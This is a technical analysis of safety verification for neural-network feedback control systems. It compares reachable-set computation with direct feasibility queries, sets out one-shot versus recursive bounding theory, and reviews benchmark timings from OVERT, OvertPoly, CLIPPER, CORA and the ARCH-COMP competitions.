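A tool that avoids all intermediate sets can still fail to prove a system safe if it encloses the final reachable set in a box. Suppose a state is unsafe at step 1 when a − b ≥ 0.5. All states reachable at step 1 satisfy a − b ≤ 0, so the system is safe and the query is UNSAT. But the smallest box around those states includes the corner a = 1, b = 0, where a − b = 1, which is unsafe. Greater symbolic depth or tighter ReLU bounds can't help, because no smaller box contains all the reachable states.

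This is the earlier condition moved forward by one step, since a(2) = a(1) − b(1). The same corner that caused a loss at the final step would cause a loss at an intermediate step if the computation continued.

The final box loses no tightness when the unsafe set limits only one variable. Let M be the largest value of a(2) that satisfies the unrolled constraints. A query for a(2) ≥ 0.5 has a solution exactly when M ≥ 0.5. The box's upper bound on a(2) comes from maximising a(2) over the same constraints, which gives M = 0, so comparing the bound with 0.5 gives the same verdict. This holds whether the constraints are exact or relaxed, provided that both calculations use the same ones. However, the solver must finish the maximisation. If it stops early, it reports a bound somewhat above M, which may be too loose to rule out the unsafe set.

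The same argument works for any single expression that the tool can bound directly. Bounding a − b at step 1 over the unrolled system gives a maximum of 0 and proves safety without a query. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) mentions a general method, appending the property to the dynamics as extra layers and then checking feasibility. Once the property is part of the computation, its bounds no longer depend on a box around the state.

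Some unsafe sets can't be handled with one expression. Suppose a state is unsafe at step 1 if a is between −0.1 and 0.1 and b is between 0.3 and 0.4. The true system never reaches such a state, because b is at most 0.1 whenever a is. But the reachable set contains the points (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so any convex set that contains it also contains the triangle between them, which includes the unsafe rectangle. No box, zonotope or single star set can therefore prove this property without splitting. A hybrid zonotope can, because it can represent the two line segments of the ReLU separately with one two-valued weight.

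| Unsafe condition | One-step boxes | Box from the unrolled system | Exact query | Query with triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0.5 at step 2 | inconclusive | safe | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| a − b ≥ 0.5 at step 1 | inconclusive | inconclusive | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| a in [−0.1, 0.1] and b in [0.3, 0.4] at step 1 | inconclusive | inconclusive | UNSAT | SAT, but spurious |

### Relaxed functions

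The spurious answer in the table comes from the triangle relaxation, not from storing sets. The relaxation allows every combination of a and b inside the triangle, so a query that uses it finds a "violation" there. A query that relaxes functions is loose wherever the relaxations are loose, just as a set computation is. Akinwande and colleagues' comparison of two unicycle runs isolates this effect, because the runs differed only in the relaxation used.

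Boxes can make the relaxations looser, even in a calculation that never restarts from a box. At step 3, b equals ReLU(a(2)), and since a(2) is never positive, b(3) is always 0. Drawing the triangle for this unit requires a range for a(2), which tools commonly take from the one-step boxes. With the range [−2, 1], the triangle's upper line is (a(2) + 2)/3. The unrolled calculation gives the correct bound of 0 on a(2), but the line still allows b(3) to be as large as 2/3, compared with 1 for one-step boxes. If the tool first recomputes the range of a(2) from the unrolled system, the unit is always off and the bound on b(3) drops to 0.

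Exact ReLU encodings avoid this problem, but smooth functions such as the sine have no exact encoding. OVERT can compensate for a wide range by adding segments, whereas a tool that bounds the function with one line above and one below must split the range or recompute it.

### When unrolling is guaranteed to help

Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, compared computing bounds one step at a time, which they call recursive, with encoding all the steps together, which they call one-shot. The one-shot version uses the exact connections between steps, and they proved that its bounds are at least as tight as the recursive ones for a large class of verification methods. They also found a method for which the one-shot bounds can be looser.

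The theorem covers methods that compute each bound by solving an optimisation problem, whether they do so openly or only in effect. Let h₀, …, h_L be all the values in the unrolled loop, from the starting state to the final one. Each operation k, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU, has a constraint set S_k that links its output to its inputs. The method solves

minimise J(h_L), subject to (inputs of h_k, h_k) ∈ S_k for every operation k,

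with the starting state restricted to the initial set. J might be the final value of θ, for example. Chen and colleagues call the method separable if the constraints for different operations don't share any auxiliary variables. The mixed-integer encoding satisfies this, because each ReLU has its own binary variable.

The proof rewrites the recursive analysis as one larger problem. When a tool stores a box at an intermediate step, each face of the box comes from its own optimisation, and therefore from its own trajectory. A state belongs to the box if it lies on the right side of every face, even if no single trajectory leads to it. The larger problem therefore contains a separate copy of the early steps for each face, and a copy of the later steps that starts from anywhere in the box. Every solution of the one-shot problem gives a solution of the larger one, because the same trajectory can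 be used in every copy. Separability ensures that this doesn't break any constraint. The minimum of the larger problem therefore can't be higher than that of the one-shot problem, and it may be lower if the larger problem also allows other solutions.

In the worked example, the recursive analysis gets a maximum of 1 for a(2) by taking a from the trajectory that starts at 1 and b from one that starts at −1. The one-shot analysis has to take both from the same trajectory.

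Chen and colleagues describe the one-shot sets as tighter, but the theorem allows the two analyses to give equally tight sets. With the lower line ReLU(a) ≥ 0, both gave a(2) ≤ 1, so unrolling didn't tighten the bound. The proof assumes that both analyses use the same constraints for each operation. A tool that picks the slope of a lower line from the unit's current range might pick different slopes in the two analyses, and then the theorem doesn't directly apply.

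Many common methods are separable, including all complete verifiers for ReLU networks, linear programs with the triangle relaxation, and backward propagation of linear bounds, as in CROWN. Sidrane and Tumova rely on the same condition when they define the tightest possible sequence of sets as the one that starts every calculation from the initial set.

#### The counterexample

Forward propagation of linear bounds is the exception. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) defines forward and backward propagation for general networks. The forward method works from input to output and expresses the bounds on each value as linear functions of the original inputs. The backward method, which CROWN uses, starts from the output.

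Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network to approximate a two-dimensional oscillator and bounded its states with one-shot and recursive boxes. The one-shot boxes were tighter with the backward method but looser over two steps with the forward method. The team could not find any separable optimisation problem that the forward method solves, so their theorem doesn't cover that method.

Unrolling can loosen the bounds, as a small example shows. Suppose that b(1) = ReLU(a(0)) as before, and that the network at the next step computes 2b in one unit and b in another, both always on, and subtracts the second from the first. The result is b, which lies between 0 and 1. The recursive analysis starts the step from the stored range of b and treats b as an input, so it gets 2b − b = b and the correct range.

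The one-shot forward analysis bounds every quantity in terms of a(0). With the lower line ReLU(a) ≥ 0, it has 0 ≤ b ≤ (a(0) + 1)/2. To bound the difference 2b − b from above, it subtracts the lower bound of b, which is 0, from the upper bound of 2b, which is a(0) + 1. This gives an upper bound of 2, and the same reasoning gives a lower bound of −1. These bounds are loose because the analysis bounds the two units separately before subtracting, so the two copies of b no longer cancel. The backward method starts from the difference, simplifies 2b − b to b, and only then replaces b by its bounds, which gives [0, 1].

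Storing a set, then, isn't always looser. In the forward method it can remove accumulated slack, because the next step starts from values that the tool treats as exact inputs. This slack doesn't arise for a zonotope in this case, because both units use the same generators, which cancel in the subtraction.

#### Results on a cart-pole

Chen and colleagues also measured the difference on a cart that balances a pole. They trained one ReLU network, with two layers of 100 units, to imitate the whole closed loop at intervals of 0.05 seconds, and computed boxes using linear programs with the triangle relaxation. The recursive boxes became uninformative within 8 steps, while the one-shot boxes remained useful for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion. For the first 8 steps, the solver took 161.3 seconds in the one-shot analysis and 3.1 seconds in the recursive one.

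The second test used a more complicated model, with a linear part, a network of 50 tanh units for the remaining dynamics, a controller of 100 ReLUs and a bounded disturbance at each step. It used backward linear bounds, which are looser than the linear programs. The one-shot boxes were again tighter, but only over a horizon of three steps, and they took 2.22 seconds to compute, compared with 1.01 for the step-by-step boxes. After three steps, both analyses were too loose to be useful. Unrolling removes the loss from intermediate shapes, but in this system relaxing the functions was enough on its own to make the bounds too loose.

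Better shapes can also narrow the gap. For the oscillator, Chen and colleagues replaced four-faced boxes with eight-faced polygons, which brought the recursive sets closer to the one-shot sets. In the worked example, storing bounds on a − b at step 1, along with those on a and b, lets a one-step calculation recover the exact range of a(2), between −1 and 0. The right expression to bound is easy to see in this case. With many state variables, each extra face requires another optimisation, and Chen and colleagues say that finding a good set of faces remains a challenge.

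### What the experiments with OVERT showed

The theorem shows which bounds can't be looser, but not how much they differ in practice. Sidrane and colleagues reported some of the first measurements in 2021. On the pendulum, one-step boxes were too loose to prove the property, but sets computed over longer blocks proved it for both controllers and stayed close to the trajectories from a million simulations.

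Sidrane and colleagues also ran NNV, a tool that stores star sets, on the pendulum with the smaller controller. Over the first 20 steps, the dimensions of its sets were up to three to four orders of magnitude larger than those of OVERT's boxes, and NNV could not prove the property. From step 21 on, its sets no longer contained the true reachable set, and by step 24 they had collapsed to lines. They think numerical errors caused this because the sets had reached dimensions of around a million, which would mean that looseness also made NNV unsound.

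The comparison shows that a flexible shape isn't enough to keep the sets tight, but it is old and doesn't show which source of looseness was responsible. NNV relaxed the ReLUs and worked one step at a time. It also had no built-in support for discrete-time systems, so Sidrane and colleagues had to add it.

The benefit was smaller elsewhere. For a pendulum controller with one layer of 25 tanh units, the one-step boxes and the multi-step sets both followed the simulations closely at step 20. Xie and Alanwar's condition may partly explain why longer blocks helped only modestly on the adaptive cruise control. The car in front moves independently of the network, and all the coefficients in its equations are nonnegative except for a tiny friction term, so one-step boxes should lose almost nothing on that half of the system.

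OVERT's queries proved no more properties than its sets did, partly because of which properties were chosen. The pendulum's unsafe set limits only the angle, the property for the cart with the rotating weight limits only one position, and the sets for the cruise control bounded the safety margin directly. In these cases the final box loses no tightness that matters to the property, so the queries could prove more only where the few intermediate boxes were too loose. Neither method could prove that the car reaches its goal, because every trajectory misses it.

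Sidrane and Tumova's volume ratios for the car also leave out the tightness lost by enclosing the final set in a box. The ratios use a box around simulated states as their reference, not the exact reachable set, so they measure only the tightness lost to intermediate shapes and relaxed functions.

### A test with round obstacles

Whether a robot avoids an obstacle in the plane depends on two coordinates together, so an obstacle test can show how much tightness is lost by using a box for the final set. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, verified a ground robot that steers between two circular obstacles for 52 steps. Like CLIPPER, their tool CARV starts with one-step boxes and encodes several steps together only when a box fails the safety check. The user sets the maximum number of steps encoded together. For this robot,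 one-step boxes were tight enough for the first 34 steps.

Each method's spare precision was tested by enlarging both obstacles, originally 2.2 and 1.6 in radius, by the same amount until verification failed.

| Method | Largest increase in radius verified |
|---|---|
| Fixed blocks of 8 steps | less than 0.002 |
| Initial set split into 648 pieces, one-step boxes | 0.11 |
| CARV, at most 10 steps together | 0.20 |
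| CARV, at most 24 steps together | 0.29 |
| Limit for any method whose final sets are boxes | 0.33 |

CARV lost 0.13, the difference between 0.20 and 0.33, to intermediate boxes and relaxed functions when it encoded at most 10 steps together. With 24 steps, it lost only 0.04. The splitting result doesn't show the best that method can do, because the 648 pieces used all the available memory and Rober and How didn't try a finer division.

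With fixed blocks, more depth doesn't help if it comes at the wrong steps. Blocks of 8 steps verified the original problem, but every longer block tested, up to 24 steps, failed. This is probably because the longer blocks left longer runs of one-step boxes between the deeper calculations, and one of these runs passed close to an obstacle. CARV succeeded with every limit from 8 to 24 because it recomputes the sets that touch an obstacle.

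Beyond an increase of 0.33, the smallest box around the reachable states overlaps an obstacle, so no amount of unrolling can produce a proof with a single box. A query with the circle itself as a constraint could still succeed if the robot has room to spare and the relaxations are tight enough. Rober and How compared only methods that compute sets, so their test shows where a single box must fail but not how large an increase a query could handle.

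## How long each method takes

Most timing comparisons, like the obstacle test, are between tools that compute reachable sets. The 2021 OVERT experiments are more useful here because Sidrane and colleagues ran both methods on the same problems, with the same encoding, solver and machine. They also ran two outside tools on the two smaller problems, with a limit of 12 hours per run.

| Problem | OVERT, sets | OVERT, queries | NNV, sets | dReal, queries |
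|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 50 units, 25 steps | 99 s | 77 s | 483 s, no proof | no answer in 12 hours |
| Cart with rotating weight, 75 units, 15 steps | 232 s | 79 s | no answer in 12 hours | 12,655 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, 300 units, 15 steps | over 18 hours | under 9 minutes | not run | not run |

OVERT proved all three properties with both methods. The queries were also reliably faster on its other benchmarks, but usually by less than a factor of ten. Sidrane and colleagues say the queries were 10 to 100 times faster for every version of the cart, but by their own figures they were only three times faster for the smallest controller.

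dReal answers queries about general nonlinear formulas and was not designed for neural networks. It did prove the property for the smallest cart controller, but it took three and a half hours, 160 times as long as OVERT's queries. NNV was already tracking nearly 2 million polytopes by step 8 of the same problem. Sidrane and colleagues attribute this to ReLUs, which can split a set in two. That is surprising, because they had selected NNV's approximate star method, which normally relaxes a ReLU instead of splitting the set.

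Timings for dReal and NNV reveal little about sets versus queries, since dReal is comparable only with OVERT's queries and NNV only with its sets. But they do show that some of the differences between OVERT's two methods are small compared with most of the differences between tools. On the first two problems, switching from sets to queries within OVERT cut the time by factors of 1.3 and 2.9. Switching from OVERT to an outside tool that answers the same kind of question raised the time by a factor of more than 100 in three of the four cases.

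### Why the queries were faster

The usual explanation for the difference in running time is that the two methods solve different numbers of problems. For the cart, which has four state variables, computing each box takes eight optimisations, while a query takes one satisfiability check per step.

This can't explain a factor of more than 100, and it leaves out part of the query run. OVERT's feasibility algorithm also computes one-step boxes as it goes, so over 15 steps the query run solves about 120 small optimisations as well as 15 checks. The set run computes 12 one-step boxes and three five-step boxes, using 96 small optimisations and 24 larger ones. The two runs therefore solve a similar number of problems.

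The 24 five-step optimisations must account for the difference. For the largest controller, the query run took under nine minutes, including its one-step boxes, so the one-step boxes in the set run probably took no more than a few minutes. That leaves almost 18 hours for the 24 optimisations, or about 45 minutes each. The query run's 15 checks took less than nine minutes in total, even though they covered up to 15 steps at once. Proving that a value is the exact minimum was evidently far harder than proving that no value reaches the limit.

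The number of binary variables doesn't explain why the cart's sets took 18 hours either. The cart's controller and the largest car controller both have 300 hidden units, and OVERT computed the sets for both in blocks of five steps, so each network adds at most 1,500 binary variables to a program. Yet the car's sets took less than 15 minutes. The car's controller has one hidden layer and fewer than 2,000 weights, while the cart's has three layers of 100 units and about 20,500 weights. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the wide layers interact badly with the optimisation. The number of state variables mattered less. The cruise control has six variables and 55 steps, but its sets took only 1.24 times as long as those for the larger pendulum controller, with two variables and 25 steps.

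#### A property that doesn't depend on the controller

The cart's property made the query unusually easy. It requires the first state variable, p, to stay between −2 and 2. With q for the second variable and φ for the angle of the rotating weight, the equations are

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 q(t)

q(t+1) = q(t) + 0.1 (0.1 sin φ(t) − p(t)).

The network controls the rotation of the weight, so it affects p only through sin φ, which lies between −1 and 1. The distance of the point (p, q) from the origin is at most 0.99 at the start. Each step multiplies this distance by √1.01 and adds at most 0.01, so after 15 steps it is at most 1.23. Therefore p stays between −1.23 and 1.23 whatever the network outputs.

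In principle, a solver can answer UNSAT without deciding whether any unit is on or off. The set computation can't skip this step, because it must also find the extreme values of the weight's angle and angular velocity, which depend directly on the network. Most of the 18 hours was probably spent computing information that the property didn't require.

This is an advantage of queries, but the factor of more than 100 is not a good estimate of the saving for a property that depends on the controller. The saving was 22 percent for the pendulum, whose property does depend on the controller because a strong enough torque would push the rod past the limit. A set-computing tool could also have avoided much of the work on the cart by bounding p alone.

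#### Different starting points

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods encoded different numbers of steps. In the set runs, OVERT restarted from a stored box at steps 10 and 20 for the pendulum and at steps 5 and 10 for the cart, while each query started from the initial set.

Restarting shortens the programs, so this difference should mostly have favoured the reachable-set method, although a loose stored box may leave more units undecided in the next block. The queries were still faster. A cleaner test would restart both runs at the same steps or not restart either. Without restarts, the sets would be tighter, but the last optimisations for the pendulum would cover 25 steps instead of five.

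### OvertPoly against OVERTVerify and CORA

Later studies compared faster ways to compute reachable sets. In 2025, Akinwande and colleagues tested OvertPoly against CORA and against the set computation in OVERTVerify, the software package that Sidrane and colleagues released with OVERT. All three tools ran on the same type of processor.

| Benchmark | OvertPoly, time (s) | OVERTVerify, time (s) | CORA, time (s) | OvertPoly, volume | OVERTVerify, volume | CORA, volume |
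|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.0527 | 0.0524 | 1.84 |
| Cruise control, 50 steps | 12.3 | 111 | 4.8 | 0.0134 | 0.0132 | 684,160 |
| Cart with rotating weight, 20 steps | 562 | 984 | no proof | 0.666 | 0.643 | 603 |
| Unicycle, 50 steps | 3,941 | 16,348 | crashed | 0.0000156 | 0.0000098 | none |

The volumes are for the final sets. On the unicycle, OvertPoly took about an hour and OVERTVerify took four and a half hours. OvertPoly's set had 60 percent more volume, but because the unicycle has four state variables, the box is only about 12 percent wider in each. CORA proved the cruise control property despite its enormous set, because the property involves only some of the six variables.

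The pendulum times probably don't show how long it takes to prove this requirement. In their later paper on CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues found by simulation that the discrete-time pendulum violates it even from a slightly smaller initial set. If the controller is the same, the pendulum in the OvertPoly test violates it too.

#### The controller's weights and the encoding

Akinwande and colleagues also trained new controllers for the cart and the unicycle. Some had the same architecture as the originals, and others had half or twice as many units per layer. OvertPoly took 1.97 seconds to verify the new cart controller of the original size, compared with 562 for the original controller, and OVERTVerify took 2.16 seconds, compared with 984. Verifying the cart controller with twice as many units per layer took about three seconds with either tool. Verification time can differ by a factor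 of several hundred between two networks with the same architecture, which is more than the difference between the tools.

Larger networks didn't always take longer to verify for the unicycle either. OvertPoly took 1,308 seconds with 250 units, 1,165 with 500 and 2,952 with 1,000. OVERTVerify took 9,294, 4,782 and 13,927 seconds at the same sizes.

How a tool formulates the optimisation problem also affects its running time. OvertPoly records which variables each equation depends on and leaves irrelevant variables out of each optimisation. Verifying the cruise control took 12 seconds with this step and 186 without it, although both versions solve the same problem. The speedup is large because each of the six update equations depends on only two or three variables.

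Several other refinements helped less. Using CROWN to bound the units' inputs reduced the cart's undecided units from 126 to 53, but the running time fell by only 13 percent. Adding 100 constraints to tighten the relaxation then cut the cart's time from 520 to 305 seconds but increased the time for a 30-step version of the unicycle from 1,949 to 2,285 seconds. A more compact encoding of the dynamics, used in place of those constraints, cut the running time by about a third on the cart and a sixth on the unicycle.

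#### Encoding up to 20 steps together

Akinwande and colleagues tested the effect of varying the symbolic depth. This test is the most relevant to queries because a query about step 20 has to encode 20 steps unless it starts from a stored box. They used the attitude-control benchmark, which has six state variables, and replaced its sigmoid network with a ReLU network that had twice as many units per layer. They computed sets at every depth from 1 to 20 and added up the running times.

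OvertPoly reached depth 20 in under three hours, while OVERTVerify had used more than three hours by depth 3. However, OvertPoly's sets were less precise, with several orders of magnitude more volume at depth 20. In six dimensions, a box with 1,000 times the volume is about three times wider in each variable, which could easily determine whether a proof succeeds.

OVERTVerify solves 12 optimisations for each of these boxes. The experiment shows that exact optimisation over several steps quickly becomes impractical on this system. It didn't include a satisfiability check, so we don't know how many steps one could have handled, but a single check at depth 3 might have taken far less time, as it did for the cart.

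### CLIPPER's benchmark results

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on 12 instances from the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, after converting the benchmarks to discrete time. Four of the converted instances have properties that don't hold, so for those they only timed the set computation. CLIPPER computed sets for all four and proved the properties of six of the other eight, so they count 10 of the 12 instances as solved. CORA solved eight, immrax seven, and OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach four each.

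The times below are in seconds and cover the six properties that at least one tool proved. A dash means the tool ran but did not prove the property.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 10 | – | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 6.1 | – | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | – | – | 13.3 |
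| Attitude control | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 865 | unsupported | unsupported | – | – | 265 |
| Navigation, robust training | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | – | – | 7.4 |

On the cart, CLIPPER was about 1,400 times as fast as OVERTVerify and 800 times as fast as OvertPoly. Its lead over other tools that use relaxations was much smaller, and CORA was faster on three of the six. The two mixed-integer tools support only four of the 12 instances. Seven of the other eight have sigmoid or tanh units, and the eighth, the airplane benchmark, has 12 state variables and six control inputs, which produce mixed-integer programs too large for either tool.

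Part of CLIPPER's speed comes from hardware. It computed its bounds on an ordinary graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory, while the mixed-integer programs ran on the main processor. This advantage is fair in practice, but it means the times don't measure the algorithms alone.

The times for the two mixed-integer tools probably come from the earlier OvertPoly paper. Akinwande and colleagues describe running both tools with version 13 of the Gurobi solver, but all eight times match the OvertPoly paper's after rounding, and a new run would be unlikely to reproduce a computation of four and a half hours to the second. Reusing the times would matter for differences of a few percent, but it would matter little for a factor of 1,400, especially as both papers used the same type of processor.

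The paper also gives a time step of 1 for the cart, which can't be right. With that step, every trajectory from the initial set leaves the safe region at step 3, whatever the controller does, so no sound tool could prove the property. The OvertPoly paper used a step of 0.1, and this one presumably did too. If so, the 20 steps cover two seconds, while the original competition benchmark covers 20 seconds.

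### Why the same tool succeeds in one paper and fails in another

In the OvertPoly paper, CORA couldn't prove the cart's property and crashed on the unicycle. In the CLIPPER paper, it proved the cart's property in 2.0 seconds and the unicycle's in 13.3 seconds, about 280 and 300 times faster than OvertPoly. OvertPoly's reported advantage over CORA on the harder benchmarks therefore no longer holds.

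The two comparisons used different CORA setups. For the OvertPoly comparison, Akinwande and colleagues report the lowest-precision settings that verify each property, and they don't mention splitting the initial set. For CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues used the 2026 version of CORA, let it split the initial set recursively, and took most options from the scripts CORA's developers wrote for the competition. They had previously used the same options for every benchmark, and the change made the reachable sets smaller without altering any verdict, so CORA evidently didn't need individual tuning to succeed. The splitting, the newer version or the way each team set up the discrete-time model could explain the difference, but neither paper tests these separately.

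The opposite happened with cruise control, where CORA took 4.8 seconds in the first paper and 60.4 in the second. The second paper used a lower limit on the complexity of CORA's sets because the developers' value made the tool crash.

Results from the competition raise a similar problem. In the competition, the tools analyse the original continuous-time systems, and their developers choose the settings. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach proved the cruise control, cart, unicycle and both navigation properties in the 2026 competition, but it proved none of them in the CLIPPER paper. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code to apply the discretised equations directly. The discretised systems behave differently from the originals, and the modified tool may also handle them less well than a version adapted by its own developers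 would.

This casts doubt on one of their explanations, that CORA failed on attitude control because its set representation needs more computation as the number of variables and the size of the network grow. In the competition, CORA verified that benchmark in 5.2 seconds and the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, in 33.4 seconds, so the number of variables alone can't explain the failure.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

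ARCH-COMP avoids some of these problems, because each team configures its own tool and the organisers run all of them on the same server. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV took part in 2025, and all but NNV returned in 2026. The benchmarks and hardware stayed the same, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the returning tools verified and falsified essentially the same instances as in 2025.

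The 2026 times for a selection of properties that hold, in seconds, were:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67.3 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,466 | undecided |
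| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | undecided |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |

No tool was fastest on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, which had to split the initial set, but CROWN-Reach was three times as fast as CORA on the standard navigation controller. Immrax verified the cruise control in 0.12 seconds, but it assumed a controller that reacts continuously, so its times aren't directly comparable with the others.

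CORA either proved the specification or confirmed a violation in 21 of the 23 instances in its results, including one on a smaller initial set. CROWN-Reach did so in 21 of 22, JuliaReach in 15 of 17 and immrax in 6 of 6. These figures overstate the performance of tools with short lists, since a team can leave out an instance that its tool doesn't support or can't verify. JuliaReach's list, for example, omits the standard navigation controller.

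The largest change between the two years came when JuliaReach's developers rewrote their Taylor-model libraries, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed down the old code. The time for the cart fell from 232 seconds to 66, and for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. These speedups are about as large as the 2.9-fold difference in time between OVERT's sets and its queries on the smallest cart controller, so differences of this size between two separate tools are weak evidence about their methods.

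#### Competitors without queries

All five tools compute reachable sets, so neither competition shows how a tool that only answers queries would have performed. An earlier round included one, VenMas, the mixed-integer tool that Akintunde and colleagues used for the aircraft advisory system in 2020.

That system is still among the benchmarks, but the times can't be compared directly. VenMas's nine-and-a-half-minute proof covered all 729 sequences of the pilot's choices over six seconds. In 2026, CORA verified some of the slower initial descents over ten steps in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but only for one fixed rule for choosing the acceleration, either always the middle value or always the value that brings the aircraft closer together. Neither rule covers every sequence, since an acceleration that looks worst now may change the next advisory and lead to a better outcome.

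Finding a violation takes much less computation than proving safety. CORA and CROWN-Reach first simulate random trajectories, and JuliaReach starts from a chosen point. All three found the violations for the fastest initial descents in less than a tenth of a second, while VenMas had needed a few seconds on older hardware. One of the main uses of queries is to find faults that occur within a few steps, but simulation finds a violation sooner when a large share of the initial states leads to one.

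### Whether to prefer queries when no set is needed

In 2021, Sidrane and colleagues recommended a direct feasibility query to anyone who doesn't need the reachable set itself. The benchmark for their largest cart controller also appears in the later papers, apparently with the same controller and initial set, so comparing the results shows how the situation has changed.

| Run | Steps | Result | Time |
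|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT, queries (2021) | 15 | verdict on p | under 9 minutes |
| OVERT, blocks of five steps (2021) | 15 | sets | over 18 hours |
| OVERTVerify, one-step boxes (2025) | 20 | sets | 984 s |
| OvertPoly, one-step boxes (2025) | 20 | sets | 562 s |
| CORA (2026) | 20 | sets | 2.0 s |
| CLIPPER (2026) | 20 | sets | 0.7 s |

The later runs covered more steps and had to show that all four variables stay between −2 and 2, which does depend on the controller. They also used newer hardware. Much of the drop from 18 hours to 984 seconds probably came from giving up the five-step optimisations, which this property did not require. The further drop to a few seconds came with tools that relax the network instead of encoding it exactly.

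Following the 2021 advice literally and posing a mixed-integer query would now probably take longer than computing sets with CORA or CLIPPER. The newer results don't contradict that advice, which compared two uses of the same solver. They show that the choice between exact encoding and relaxation now affects the time more than the choice between computing a set and computing a verdict.

The gap in time between computing sets and computing verdicts should also be smaller in tools that use linear bounds. Such a tool computes each bound in a fixed sequence of substitutions, without optimisations like OVERT's 45-minute ones, and the time hardly depends on how close the bound comes to the limit. A box for the cart requires eight bounds and a verdict on p requires two, so the box should take at most about four times as long. A graphics processor can narrow the difference further by computing several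 bounds at once.

The difference in running time can return once the tool starts splitting the problem into subproblems. With a direct feasibility query, the tool needs only a verdict, so it can drop a subproblem as soon as the bound clears the limit, which it can't do when computing a reachable set. This should save the most time when most subproblems clear the limit easily, and the least when the system passes close to the unsafe set.

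For a single property, it therefore makes sense to compute quick one-step sets first and query several steps at once only if those sets are too loose. CLIPPER already works much like this, although in its tests the final output is sets. A direct way to test the 2021 advice on current software would be to run CLIPPER twice with the same relaxations and splitting rule, once for a verdict and once for a box of a stated tightness. Akinwande and colleagues don't report such a pair of runs.

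Their emergency-braking experiment comes closest to measuring only the time needed to reach verdicts. It tried to settle the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Together with related runs, it took 120 hours on a much larger graphics processor and settled 1,116 cells. But 1,105 of those results apparently follow from a calculation that ignores the network. This calculation assumes that the controller never brakes and only drag slows the car, then checks whether the car still stops before the obstacle. It takes microseconds per cell, and a similar check would have settled the cart's property in 2021, making both the 18-hour and the nine-minute computations unnecessary.

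## What each answer can be used for

The comparison of running times covered the case where the user has one property to check and needs only a verdict. But engineers often want to tighten a limit, move a goal or find out why a check failed. Reachable sets help with some of these tasks and solver answers with others.

### Checking more than one property

OVERT's car benchmark shows the main advantage of having the sets. Sidrane and colleagues computed sets for the ten steps and compared them with the goal rectangle. If a set lies inside the rectangle, every trajectory is in the goal at that step, and if the two don't touch, no trajectory is. A partial overlap proves neither. None of the car's sets lay inside the rectangle, so they didn't prove that the car reaches its goal. But none touched it either, which proved that the car doesn't reach the goal within ten steps, whatever its starting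 state. The second result took almost no extra computation.

With queries, these are separate problems. A first query can find a trajectory that stays outside the goal, but other trajectories might still reach it. To rule that out, the solver must check whether any trajectory is inside the goal at each step. It can reuse the constraints for the loop, which don't depend on the property, but it has to search again.

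An UNSAT answer carries over to looser limits. If the pendulum's angle never falls below −0.2167, it never falls below −0.3 either, but it might still fall below −0.1. If the smallest angle in the computed sets is −0.05, the engineer can rule out violations of all three limits and see the margin for each. The engineer can also compute a bound on the smallest angle with repeated queries, choosing limits that halve the remaining interval each time. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000.

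The reachable sets can be reused to check another property only if their stored shape suits that property. For example, separate ranges for positions and speeds may be too loose to check the cruise control's safety margin, which depends on both.

### Replaying a counterexample

A SAT answer comes with a complete trajectory. To find out whether the violation is real, the user can replay it:

1. Take the starting state from the answer, along with any disturbances or choices made by the environment.
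2. Simulate the true equations and the actual network from that state, ignoring the solver's later values.
3. Check the property along the simulated trajectory. If it fails there, the violation is real. If it holds, the counterexample is spurious.

In the earlier example with b = ReLU(a), a state was unsafe if a was between −0.1 and 0.1 and b was between 0.3 and 0.4. With the triangle relaxation, a solver might return a = 0 and b = 0.35. Replaying from a = 0 gives b = 0, so the violation is spurious. The two trajectories have the same a but different values of b, which shows that the approximation failed at this ReLU, so the tool should split the unit or encode it exactly.

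In the pendulum, small differences add up. If the bounds let v fall 0.01 below the sine at every step, each step can lower the velocity by an extra 0.002, and after ten steps the angle can be 0.009 too low, ignoring how gravity and the controller respond to the change. A solver trajectory that reaches −0.22 may be spurious, while one that reaches −0.3 is probably real. Sidrane and colleagues expect the solver's trajectory and the true one to differ negligibly because OVERT's bounds are so tight. That is reasonable for a clear violation, but a solver stops at the first solution it finds, which may only just cross the limit.

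A spurious counterexample doesn't prove that the system is safe, since another starting state may lead to a real violation. The user still has to tighten the approximation and run the query again.

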